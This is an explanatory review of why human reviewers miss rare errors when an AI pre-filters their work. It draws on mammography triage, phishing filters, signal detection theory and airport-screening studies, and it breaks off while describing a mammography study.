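# Low-prevalence effects and vigilance decrement when AI pre-filters human review

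## The review tasks and how errors are counted

People searching for a target miss it more often when it is rare than when it is common, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. The vigilance decrement is a separate phenomenon in which detection declines the longer a person spends on a monitoring task. Both are relevant when an AI system first goes through a large body of material (scans, emails, benefit claims, draft letters) and a person then checks part of it.

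Between March 2022 and January 2024, Esperanza Elías-Cabot, of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba, Spain, and her colleagues compared two ways of reading the screening mammograms of 31,301 women. In the standard arrangement, two people read every examination. In the other, according to the trial's abstract as reproduced by France's Institut National du Cancer, examinations that the AI classed as low-risk were recorded as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read each of the rest with the AI's support. The radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower than under the standard arrangement. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reported that radiologists still read about one third of examinations, which means the software had removed most of the women before the radiologists' review.

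### Four ways to divide the work

The baseline is radiologists reading every case without AI. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, two radiologists in Germany's screening programme independently read four images of each woman. If either finds the case suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist, and if the suspicion remains, the woman is recalled for further tests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* reports that two readers are also the norm in most organised European programmes. Nearly all of this effort goes into reading images of healthy women. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, gave a figure of three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. A hospital short of radiologists therefore has clear reason to want software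 that removes the obvious negatives. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* calls software used this way a "rule-out" device.

When an AI pre-filters the items, the human reads only those it flags as suspicious, so nobody sees a bad item that the AI wrongly clears. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* calculated this trade-off for 2,652 examinations, 653 of them with cancer, which an AI had scored from 1 to 10. If radiologists read only the examinations that scored above 5, they would have 47% fewer to read but would never see 7% of the true-positive examinations. With a cut-off of 2, those figures would fall to 17% and 1%. Chest X-rays could also be pre-filtered. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that between 1% and 20% of them show some pathology, depending on the study.

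In email, by contrast, a security filter removes the messages it recognises as malicious, and the recipient reviews the rest in their inbox. Any phishing message there is one the filter missed, and it sits among a great many legitimate ones. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) studied this situation in *Hacking The Human*. To test how rarity affects detection, they had three groups of people sort emails of which 20%, 5% or 1% were malicious, as recounted in *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*.

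Flagged-pile and cleared-pile work are both residue review, because the human sees only what the AI passes on. An organisation can also staff both piles. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, by comparing review of AI-flagged cases alone with a combined scheme in which ordinary review can also reach unflagged cases. When the simulated AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target under flagged-only review and 25 under the combined scheme. When it flagged all of them, the counts were 21 and 27. Human review of the cleared pile therefore makes up for much of what a weak filter misses. Flagged cases, however, get no ordinary review afterwards in the simulation, so an error remains if the person handling the flag fails to correct it.

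In the remaining arrangement, confirmation review, the AI does the work and a person approves each piece of output, most of which is correct. A doctor approves a drafted reply to a patient, or a lawyer signs a drafted brief. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common label "in the loop" for a human who approves each decision, and "on the loop" for one who monitors and steps in on exceptions. The reviewer is now looking for the AI's own mistakes, which can be rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites rates of 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for omissions in AI-written clinical summaries, and notes that such rates are low enough for individual errors to escape attention but add up over many summaries. In an experiment summarised in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted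 in AI-drafted patient messages. This result doesn't by itself show whether the rarity of errors or the AI draft was to blame, and the same physicians might miss just as much in a colleague's letter.

### One thousand items, ten of them bad

A small invented example is enough to define the few measures needed to compare these arrangements. Suppose 1,000 items arrive and 10 of them contain a target, which could be a cancer, a malicious email or an AI error. The prevalence, the share of items that contain a target, is 1%. Three reviewers go through the same 1,000 items.

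| | Passes everything | Low criterion | High criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad items reported | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Bad items missed | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Good items wrongly reported | 0 | 50 | 6 |
| Good items passed | 990 | 940 | 984 |
| Catch rate | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.0% | 94.8% | 98.9% |
| Discriminability (d′) | not defined | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The catch rate is the share of bad items that the reviewer reports, and the miss rate is the share of bad items that the reviewer doesn't report. The false-alarm rate is the share of *good* items that the reviewer wrongly reports, so its denominator is the 990 good items, not all 1,000.

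The reviewer who passes everything has the best overall accuracy in the table and has caught nothing. This reviewer need not have opened a single file. The reason is that accuracy is a weighted average:

$$\text{accuracy} = p \times \text{catch rate} + (1-p) \times (1-\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $p$ is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, the whole distance between catching nothing and catching everything is worth one percentage point, which a reviewer can lose again with ten false alarms. The same trap awaits anyone who evaluates software. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* warns that with a rare disease a model can score high accuracy by putting most patients in the majority class, and recommends that researchers report the counts themselves. A claim that a human-plus-AI process is "99% accurate" therefore says next to nothing about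 rare errors until someone supplies the prevalence and the catch rate.

The other two reviewers differ in a subtler way. They are equally good at telling bad items from good ones, but the second wants more evidence before reporting anything. Signal detection theory, the standard framework for yes-or-no judgements of this kind, separates the two matters. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", is how well a reviewer can tell targets from non-targets, whatever their readiness to say yes. The criterion is how much evidence they demand before they do say yes. With $H$ for the catch rate and $F$ for the false-alarm rate,

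$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

where $z$ turns a proportion into a distance from the mean of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Both reviewers come out at a d′ of about 2.5. Their criteria are 0.40 and 1.25, and the higher number means a greater reluctance to report.

That reluctance has some merit. The reviewer with the low criterion reports 58 items, only 8 of which are bad, so colleagues who follow up will find nothing about six times out of seven. The reviewer with the high criterion reports 11 items, 5 of which are bad. Moving from the low criterion to the high one avoids 44 false alarms but misses 3 more bad items. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the items are. Wolfe points out that in screening for cancers or for threats at an airport, a drop in false alarms does not easily make up for extra misses.

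Discriminability (d′) can mislead when targets are few. It can't be calculated for the reviewer who passes everything without looking, because $z$ of zero is minus infinity. A common repair, also used in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of items behind that rate. Applied to this table, the repair gives this reviewer a d′ of about 1.6, only because there are 10 bad items and 990 good ones. A d′ based on a handful of targets is therefore less trustworthy than its decimal places suggest, and it should be reported with the raw counts.

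The criterion applies to something the reviewer has looked at, while the quitting threshold is how long they search without finding a target before deciding that nothing is there. In models of search, as Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022) explain in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, searchers answer "absent" when they reach this threshold. Someone who stops at page 25 of a 40-page file will miss an error on page 30, however little evidence they would have needed to report it. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that people who search for rare targets also answer "nothing there" sooner, and argued that prevalence affects both the criterion and the quitting threshold.

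Eye-tracking studies of radiologists show a similar division. Wolfe describes a classic scheme with three kinds of miss: the eyes never land on the target, they land on it for less than about half a second, or they dwell on it and the radiologist still doesn't report it. Researchers have traditionally assumed the three are about equally common. Quitting early would mostly produce misses in which the eyes never reach the target, and a high criterion would mostly produce misses after a long look, so the two probably need different remedies. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) note a limit to the idea of a quitting threshold in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*: a person who watches a continuously changing display has no separate items to quit.

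The word "sensitivity" often causes confusion in this literature because, as Wolfe notes, it means the catch rate in medicine and d′ in psychology. A psychologist would say that the two reviewers with the same d′ have the same sensitivity, while a doctor would say that one has a sensitivity of 80% and the other 50%. When Wolfe and Van Wert report that sensitivity did not vary with prevalence, they mean d′, and misses in their experiments did rise as prevalence fell. Using the terms "catch rate" and "discriminability" avoids this confusion.

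### Errors that nobody counts

Outside the laboratory, people can rarely fill in the whole table. False alarms tend to come to light, since a recalled woman has further tests and a blocked payment draws a complaint. In Wolfe's example, a patient whose case was missed may leave the clinic, and no one there learns of the error. A manager who judges the three reviewers by their known errors would probably prefer the one who passes everything, because that reviewer raises no false alarms.

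Errors in generated text are harder to count than errors in sorting documents. When lawyers use software to sort a fixed set of documents into relevant and irrelevant, they can estimate what share of the relevant ones it found. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) contrasts this with an AI-drafted brief, which has no such denominator. A lawyer can look up a fabricated citation, but the paper argues that reviewing the draft cannot, even in principle, reveal a controlling precedent it leaves out, short of doing the work again. This is probably too strong as a claim about what reviewers manage in practice. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the physicians who checked AI-drafted messages caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors, presumably because doctors have some idea of what a reply should contain. The researchers could make that comparison only because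 they had planted the errors and knew how many there were.

### Does the arrangement change the catch rate?

The central question is whether the arrangement itself makes the reviewer less likely to catch an error that remains. Projections of what AI sorting will save tend to assume that it doesn't. The SNAP simulation holds human success in correcting flagged errors at 80% while it varies how many errors the AI flags. In a separate check, the modellers lower the human rate, but they choose the lower rate themselves rather than deriving it from the filter's effect. The mammography study with the scores from 1 to 10 reused readings that 101 radiologists had made in earlier experiments. About a quarter of the examinations in that collection showed cancer, compared with three or four in a thousand in real screening. The radiologists had also read them without a filter, so they could not have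 adapted to one.

Any filter that beats chance makes bad items more common in the flagged pile and rarer in the cleared pile. If catch rates change with prevalence, they should shift in opposite directions for reviewers of the two piles, and a fixed catch rate will be wrong for both.

The answer matters in law because the person who signs is often held responsible for the error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes human oversight as the safeguard on which every legal regime it examines relies. *Flow-by-Flow* reports that courts have issued a growing number of decisions about invented authorities in lawyers' filings, including an appellate case in which neither the lawyer who filed the non-existent precedents nor the trial court had caught them.

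## The low-prevalence effect: why rare targets are missed

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search displays for a tool and say whether one was present. With searches for knives in luggage and tumours in mammograms in mind, they made the displays somewhat like X-rays, with semi-transparent grey photographs of objects overlapping on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, so the difference must come from how rarity affects the searcher.

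Laboratories struggle to study much rarer targets, because they need 1,000 displays to get one data point on an item that appears once in 1,000. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for contraband in simulated X-rays of carry-on bags. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the data covered about 200 million trials and 78 kinds of forbidden item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players caught 27% of those ultra-rare items, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The relation between frequency and catch rate was close to logarithmic, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the catch rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

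The gap between 27% and 92% probably overstates the effect of rarity alone. The game's designers decided which items would be rare, so the rare ones may also have been harder to see, and players had little chance to learn what they looked like. But unlike the 2005 experiment, the game could show the effect of how rare a particular kind of target is, and a kind can be very rare even where targets in general are not. Mitroff and Biggs cite architectural distortion, a sign of possible breast cancer that appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms, about a tenth of the rate of cancer itself. Someone who checks AI-drafted letters could likewise see a wrong drug dose very rarely, even if clumsy wording is common.

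### Hasty key presses

The simplest explanation is that people see the target but press the wrong key. After hundreds of displays without a target, answering "absent" becomes a habit, and people may press that key before they can stop themselves. Fleck and Mitroff tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). Twenty young adults looked for a tool among up to 17 grey photographs of toys, birds, clothes, fruit and vegetables. A tool was present in 50%, 10% or 2% of the displays, depending on the block. Each display vanished as soon as the participant answered. Half of the participants could press an extra key to reverse their previous answer.

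Participants without the extra key missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools as prevalence fell. Those who had it missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the differences between these three figures were not statistically significant. Before corrections, this group had missed 8%, 19% and 27%, similar to the group without the key, and 94% of their corrections were to misses. So they often realized just after responding that they had seen a tool. Participants without the key also seemed to notice their misses, because they slowed down by 161 milliseconds after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them about the error.

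Ten people per group are too few to support a claim as strong as the one in the paper's title. Even with corrections, misses rose from 4% to 10%, a difference that might well have been significant in a larger experiment. Participants also worked very fast, viewing 1,400 displays in about 80 minutes and answering in less than three seconds on average. Fleck and Mitroff note that a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and conclude that this kind of haste is unlikely to explain radiologists' misses.

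In their 2009 experiments, which Caruso and colleagues include in their meta-analysis, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe let people correct their answers while searching harder pictures, realistic X-ray images of luggage, and the prevalence effect remained. The reason may be clutter. Searchers might notice a hammer by itself on a white background just after answering, because they can recognize it almost at a glance, but miss a knife beneath other objects unless they look for it.

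Slowing people down did not solve the problem either. Wolfe's group penalised fast answers with "speeding tickets", and miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff objected that people may have waited before they began to search, or that monitoring their speed may have given them a second task. These objections are reasonable, but they don't explain the misses in luggage images. Haste seems to account for many of the misses in quick, easy searches but few in cluttered ones.

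### A stricter criterion and an earlier stop

The figures from the group without the correction key also fit a change of criterion. The last two rows below give discriminability (d′) and the criterion, calculated from the group's average rates.

| Prevalence | 50% | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.70% | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| Discriminability (d′) | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
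| Criterion | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Misses tripled, but d′ did not change because false alarms fell at the same time. (The d′ in the 2% column is uncertain because it is based on about six false alarms among ten people.) Caruso and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled 62 comparisons of low prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (40% to 60%) from 29 publications. People were stricter at low prevalence by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. The difference in d′ was 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

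The 1.8 estimate may be too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign that journals favored striking results, though Caruso and colleagues think the variety of tasks is a more likely cause. Also, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The direction of the shift still looks reliable, because the range in which Caruso and colleagues expect a future study's result to fall is entirely on the stricter side.

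A criterion calculated this way summarizes the counts of right and wrong answers but doesn't identify what the searcher did to produce them. Someone who presses "absent" too soon, someone who stops looking too soon and someone who sees the object but doubts it can all end up with fewer catches and fewer false alarms. To distinguish between these, Wolfe and Van Wert also measured response times. They gradually lowered prevalence from 100% to zero over 500 searches, then raised it again over the next 500. Both the criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, but d′ and the time they took to find a target did not. Because a single overall readiness to say yes could not explain these results, Wolfe and Van Wert separated the criterion, which the searcher applies to each item in turn, from the quitting threshold.

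People's behaviour also lagged behind changes in prevalence, so miss rates at the same prevalence differed depending on whether it was falling or rising. This lag apparently occurs because searchers estimate how rare targets are from recent experience.

People have reason to stop searching earlier when targets are rare, because continuing is less likely to find one. Suppose a searcher has gone through half of a display and found nothing. If half of all displays contain a target, the chance that the unsearched half contains one is one in three. If only one display in a hundred contains a target, the chance is about one in 200, although searching the rest takes just as long.

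There is direct evidence that people adjust how long they search before giving up. In their 2022 eye-movement study of quitting thresholds, Becker and colleagues secretly inserted a target into the display either early or late in the search. When targets appeared early, people looked at fewer items and gave up sooner on displays without a target, in one comparison by more than three seconds, or 25%. The experimenters varied how soon people found targets, not how often, so the results show that experience sets the quitting threshold but not how much of the low-prevalence effect comes from it.

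Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information*, raised a problem for Wolfe and Van Wert's model, in which people always answer "absent" when they end a search without finding a target. But false alarms are very common when most displays contain a target, which suggests that people who give up sometimes guess "present". This matters less for rare targets, since people who have learned that targets are rare have little reason to guess "present".

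### Targets that people look at and still miss

Eye-tracking can show whether searchers ever looked at the targets they missed. Becker and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Peltier and Becker, in which prevalence was 10%. In 76% of the misses, the searcher never looked at the target. In the other 24%, the searcher looked straight at it and failed to report it. Incomplete search is therefore the main problem, at least for arrays of this sort.

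A bias towards "not a target" at the start of each judgement may explain the remaining quarter. In the same experiment, people spent less time on each non-target when targets were rare, but more time on the targets themselves. Such a bias would produce this pattern because ordinary items quickly confirm it, while the evidence from a real target has to overcome it and sometimes doesn't.

There is another reason early stopping can't fully explain the low-prevalence effect. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) describes four experiments, some of which used rapid serial presentation, where pictures flash up one after another and the viewer can't move on early. Becker and colleagues cite this work among the experiments in which viewers still detected rare targets less well.

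Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, that people miss rare targets mainly because their attention drifts. They measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets at a prevalence of 10% or 50%. One experiment is limited support for the claim that mind wandering is the primary cause. This explanation also doesn't compete directly with the others, because a person whose mind has wandered may well look at fewer items or press the habitual key. It connects rarity with the loss of attention over a long session, which has its own research literature.

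### Moving displays, where nobody can stop early

Becker and colleagues challenged the quitting account most directly in their 2024 experiments with moving displays. If rare targets are missed mainly because people end the search too soon, the low-prevalence effect should shrink when there is no search to end. In the first experiment, 193 people looked for a T or an L among similar shapes. Some saw 240 still displays of 24 shapes, each shown for six seconds. The others watched 24 shapes drift across the screen continuously for 24 minutes and pressed a key whenever they spotted a target. Targets appeared in 40% or 10% of the six-second periods.

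People caught 48.4% of the more frequent targets and 43.5% of the rarer ones, and the drop was about the same size for moving and still displays. A second experiment had two targets, one present 40% of the time and the other 10%. People caught 41.4% of the common kind and 36.8% of the rare kind, although giving up early on a display should make them miss both kinds equally. Again, there was no sign that movement made a difference. These results fit the smartphone game, where each kind of contraband had its own frequency, and an experiment in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, where targets differed in colour or in orientation. Viewers in that experiment missed more of the orientation targets in sessions where colour targets were more common. They missed so few colour targets in any session that an effect on those would have been hard to detect.

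Becker and colleagues instead propose an activation threshold. On this view, the visual system first gives each item in the scene a rough score, based on how much it stands out and how much it resembles the target, and the searcher looks closely only at items above some threshold. When targets are rare, the threshold rises and fewer items qualify. In a still display, the searcher then runs out of candidates sooner, which looks like quitting early. In a moving display, more of the shapes drift past without a closer look.

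This account is plausible, but the experiments don't settle whether it is right. Participants worked online and unsupervised, and without eye-tracking nobody can tell whether some of them looked away from the moving display, which would be a form of quitting. The effects were small, around five percentage points, so the experiments could easily have missed a real difference between moving and still displays. The still displays also stayed on screen for the full six seconds whatever the participant pressed, so answering "absent" early didn't save time, the usual reward for quitting. Participants still answered a little faster when targets were rare (3.9 seconds against 4.2), but the experiments may have compared two tasks in which quitting mattered little. They show fairly convincingly that a low-prevalence effect can arise without quitting, but not that quitting contributes little when stopping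 early lets a person move on to the next item, as it does in most paid review work.

### What an ideal reviewer would do

Even a perfectly rational reviewer would miss more targets when they are rare, and we can use signal detection theory to calculate how many more.

Imagine that each item gives the reviewer a single impression of how suspicious it is. Impressions from bad items and from good items both follow normal curves with the same spread, and the centres of the curves are d′ standard deviations apart. The impressions overlap, so some mistakes are unavoidable. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, the reviewer should report an item when the impression is at least β times as likely to come from a bad item as from a good one, where

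$$\beta = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

and $p$ is the prevalence. The first factor is the odds against any item being bad before anyone looks at it. The best criterion and the catch rate that results from it are

$$c = \frac{\ln \beta}{d'}, \qquad H = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

where Φ turns a distance on the normal curve back into a proportion. The false-alarm rate is $\Phi(-d'/2 - c)$. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, three cases come out as follows.

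| | 50% prevalence, equal costs | 1% prevalence, equal costs | 1% prevalence, a miss costs 99 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 1 | 99 | 1 |
| Best criterion | 0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Catch rate | 84% | 10% | 84% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 0.05% | 16% |

The reviewer in the middle column has the same eyesight and training as the one on the left and makes the best possible decisions, but still misses nine targets out of ten. In 1,000 items of which 10 are bad, the reviewer's strict criterion leads to about 9 misses and, on average, half a false alarm. The lenient criterion from the left-hand column would lead to fewer than 2 misses but 157 false alarms. If every mistake counts the same, the strict criterion is better, with 9.5 mistakes instead of 159. But someone who passed everything without looking would make only 10 mistakes, so by that measure there is almost no point in having this reviewer.

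That conclusion is absurd for cancers or weapons, because missing one does far more harm than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the two factors in β cancel out and the catch rate at the best criterion returns to 84%. The strict criterion then does about 894 units of harm per 1,000 items, counting a false alarm as one unit, and the lenient one does 314. With the lenient criterion, though, the reviewer reports about 165 items to find 8 bad ones, and someone has to look into all 165.

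An ideal reviewer with a d′ of 3.7, like that of Fleck and Mitroff's participants, would make the fewest mistakes with criteria of 0, 0.6 and 1.0 at prevalences of 50%, 10% and 2%. The participants' actual criteria were about 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. They raised their criteria nearly as much as the ideal reviewer would as prevalence fell, but they were too strict at every prevalence. They had been told to treat the task like airport security, where it was imperative not to miss a "dangerous" tool. If they had taken that literally, they should have set their criteria lower than those of the ideal reviewer, for whom misses and false alarms are equally bad.

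Telling people that misses are serious, then, doesn't necessarily make them act on it. Rewards work somewhat better. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards varied between targets than when all targets earned the same. But when reward and prevalence favored different targets, prevalence affected their search more.

Much of the low-prevalence effect is therefore a sensible response to the wrong incentives. The stricter criterion roughly minimizes total errors, and reviewers who hear about every false alarm but almost none of the misses have good reason to adopt it. Stopping early can also be sensible for reviewers who mainly want to save time. Other parts of the effect are harder to defend under any incentives, because reviewers gain nothing from pressing "absent" a moment before noticing the tool or from relying on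 an outdated estimate of prevalence.

A reviewer who misses targets only because their criterion is strict can catch more by lowering it and accepting more false alarms. This doesn't help with targets the reviewer never looked at, which made up three quarters of the misses in the eye-tracking experiment. The ideal-observer calculation leaves out these misses because it assumes that every item gets a full look.

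### When rarity widens the category

A body of evidence points the other way. In 2018 Levari and colleagues showed people dots ranging from blue to purple, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. At first half of the dots came from the blue side of the range, but that share gradually fell to 6%. As blue dots became rarer, people started to call shades blue that they had earlier rejected. The same happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether proposed scientific experiments were unethical. Levari and colleagues called this prevalence-induced concept change, in which people stretch a category to include more borderline cases as examples of it become scarce.

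This shift in criterion is the reverse of the low-prevalence effect, because people become more willing to report a target. Levari's participants never learned whether their answers were right, while participants in many search experiments did. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tested whether this difference explained the opposite shifts. They recruited 60 people online and kept 51 in the analysis. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots, without any announcement.

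Once blue dots became rare, people called fewer dots blue with feedback, across all shades, and more dots blue without it. Their sensitivity (d′) hardly changed either way. A second experiment, in which 48 people sorted rounded shapes from bumpy ones, gave much the same result, except that people who had done the part with feedback first stayed strict when the feedback stopped, and their category did not widen.

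Lyu and colleagues explain the reversal by what people can keep track of. Without feedback, people know only what they have answered. They notice that they're saying "blue" less often than before, can't be sure that the dots have changed, and compensate by saying it more. With feedback, they can also keep track of their mistakes. Suppose someone gets a fifth of the blue dots and a fifth of the other dots wrong. Out of 100 dots, that makes 10 misses and 10 false alarms at 50% prevalence, but 2 misses and 18 false alarms at 10% prevalence. The person's error rates are the same, but nine out of ten corrections are now for wrongly saying "blue", and the natural reaction is to say it less.

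Blueness is partly a matter of opinion, so people who get no feedback can shift their boundary for blue, whereas whether a bag contains a knife is a matter of fact. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, tested a search task with a definite answer, finding a letter T among Ls, at prevalences of 80% and 20%. When targets were rare, the 106 people who received feedback missed more of them and gave up sooner on displays without one. The 98 people who received no feedback showed no reliable change in misses or search time, but they raised more false alarms at low prevalence. This was a conference poster and 20% is not very rare, so the result needs following up. It does agree with other recent work reviewed by Caruso and colleagues, in which people watched for road hazards in a driving task or identified cancerous blood cells. In both tasks, withholding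 feedback removed the strict bias without reliably producing a lenient one.

### What reviewers learn about their mistakes

Across their full meta-analysis, Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer was associated with a larger shift towards strictness than no feedback. The estimated difference is about one standard deviation, with a margin of error from almost zero to nearly two. They conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the low-prevalence effect in workplaces where people rarely get feedback.

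That would be good news for most reviewers, who seldom learn what they missed, but they can't count on it.

Fleck and Mitroff also gave their participants no feedback, and misses still climbed to 31%. But they announced the prevalence on the screen before each set of 200 displays and warned people that tools would generally be very rare. Caruso and colleagues suggest that feedback makes people strict mainly by teaching them how rare targets are. If so, people who already know the prevalence can become strict without feedback. An organisation gives its staff that knowledge from the first day if it tells them that the AI is right 99 times out of 100.

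Reviewers at work typically hear about their false alarms but not their misses, whereas Lyu's participants heard about all of their mistakes or none. By the reasoning of Lyu and colleagues, this one-sided feedback should push reviewers towards strictness at least as strongly as full feedback does, because it removes even the few corrections for misses.

Reviewers who get no feedback and don't know how often the AI errs are the most likely to drift in the other direction. They would object to more and more borderline items, especially where the standard is vague, such as whether a drafted reply is "misleading" or "insensitive". Their catch rate might not fall, but a manager who saw a steady number of reports could easily conclude that the AI was making as many errors as before.

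## Whether trained professionals miss rare targets too

Most of the laboratory evidence on rare targets comes from students and online volunteers, who had little practice and faced no consequences for missing one. Radiologists have trained for years and know what a missed cancer can do to a patient, so the low-prevalence effect might be weaker among them.

Training may not prevent people from missing rare targets. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues had people search X-ray images of cluttered bags for knives over five sessions while a camera tracked their eyes. They became faster and better at telling knives from harmless objects, but all of the gain in sensitivity came from recognising a knife once they looked at it. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019)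 reports that the practised searchers looked at fewer harmless objects but were no more likely to look at the knife. Five sessions is much less practice than a professional screener gets, and McCarley and colleagues did not test the effect of prevalence. But if training mainly improves recognition, it won't do much for targets that the searcher never looks at, which were the main kind of miss in Peltier and Becker's experiment.

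### Airport screeners

In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) had 125 newly trained officers examine five sets of X-ray images. In the first three sets and the fifth, at most 5% of the images contained a threat, and the officers did not learn whether their answers were right. In the fourth set, half of the images contained a threat, and the officers received full feedback. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the officers were better at spotting threats in the fourth set, and that some of the improvement carried over to the fifth. Their criterion for reporting a threat had become more lenient, which by itself would also lead them to stop more harmless bags.

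The main weakness is that prevalence and feedback changed together. An officer who learns right after a bag that they missed a gun has a reason to flag more bags, however common guns are. The set with many threats also always came fourth, after the officers had had a good deal of practice. The study therefore shows that trained screeners are still affected by the conditions they work under, but it doesn't show how much of the change was due to prevalence or what effect ten years at a checkpoint would have.

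Experience doesn't seem to reliably prevent people from missing rare targets in ID checking, a related job. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals fail to detect fake IDs when they are rare.

Eye-tracking research on baggage searches points to the same two problems that Peltier and Becker found. In the experiments that Donnelly and colleagues review, people looked at fewer objects per image when targets were rare and were more likely to dismiss a target after looking at it. They were also slower to look at the target and to identify it.

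These experiments only imitate the job, though, and some features of a real checkpoint may help screeners avoid misses. Screeners may reject a bag simply because they can't rule out a threat, and a hand search then settles the matter, so a false alarm does fairly little harm. They also look for liquids and other prohibited items that are much more common than bombs, and software projects fake weapons into some images (4% of them in one published study). Donnelly and colleagues conclude that screeners find targets more often than some laboratory versions of the task assume.

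It is less clear that finding one kind of item keeps a screener ready for another. A screener who confiscates water bottles all day could still be likely to miss a detonator, much as players of Mitroff and Biggs's smartphone game often missed its ultra-rare items.

### Why covert tests can't measure the effect

Government testers sometimes try to carry forbidden items through a checkpoint without the staff's knowledge, and the failure rates reported in the press are high. Police Magazine, citing USA Today, reported a catch rate of 40% in 75 tests at Chicago's O'Hare airport. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners and likens it to the miss rates of 40% or more that untrained people can reach in laboratory searches for rare targets.

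A covert test alone can't show a low-prevalence effect. The effect is a difference between the miss rates for the same targets at two levels of prevalence, and a covert test measures only one of those rates. Screeners who missed 60% of such items regardless of prevalence would produce the O'Hare figure with no prevalence effect.

A high failure rate could also have other causes. Testers decide what to carry and how well to hide it, and the items that led to remedial training for screeners included timers, batteries and simulated blocks of plastic explosive, which are presumably harder to recognise than a pistol. The test also covers the whole checkpoint, so if the tester has the item under their clothes, a failure may not involve X-ray images at all. Covert tests don't record how many harmless bags the same screeners stopped, so the results can't show whether screeners had a strict criterion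 for stopping a bag or couldn't recognise the item. With only 75 tests, chance alone could move the O'Hare figure by about 11 percentage points either way.

Records of projected threats would be better evidence because the software logs how many it has shown, but even these records have gaps. *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, charts the percentage of airports that did not report such data in each fiscal year from 2009 to 2014.

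### The same mammograms in the clinic and in the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, came much closer to measuring the effect in real work. They took 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, and added them under fictitious names and record numbers to the normal screening work of a large academic hospital over nine months. Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience had agreed to take part, but they didn't know which cases were planted. Each case went to just one of them. The added cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, which is still very low.

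Nine months after this phase ended, six of the fourteen readers read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. Half of the cases in that session showed cancer.

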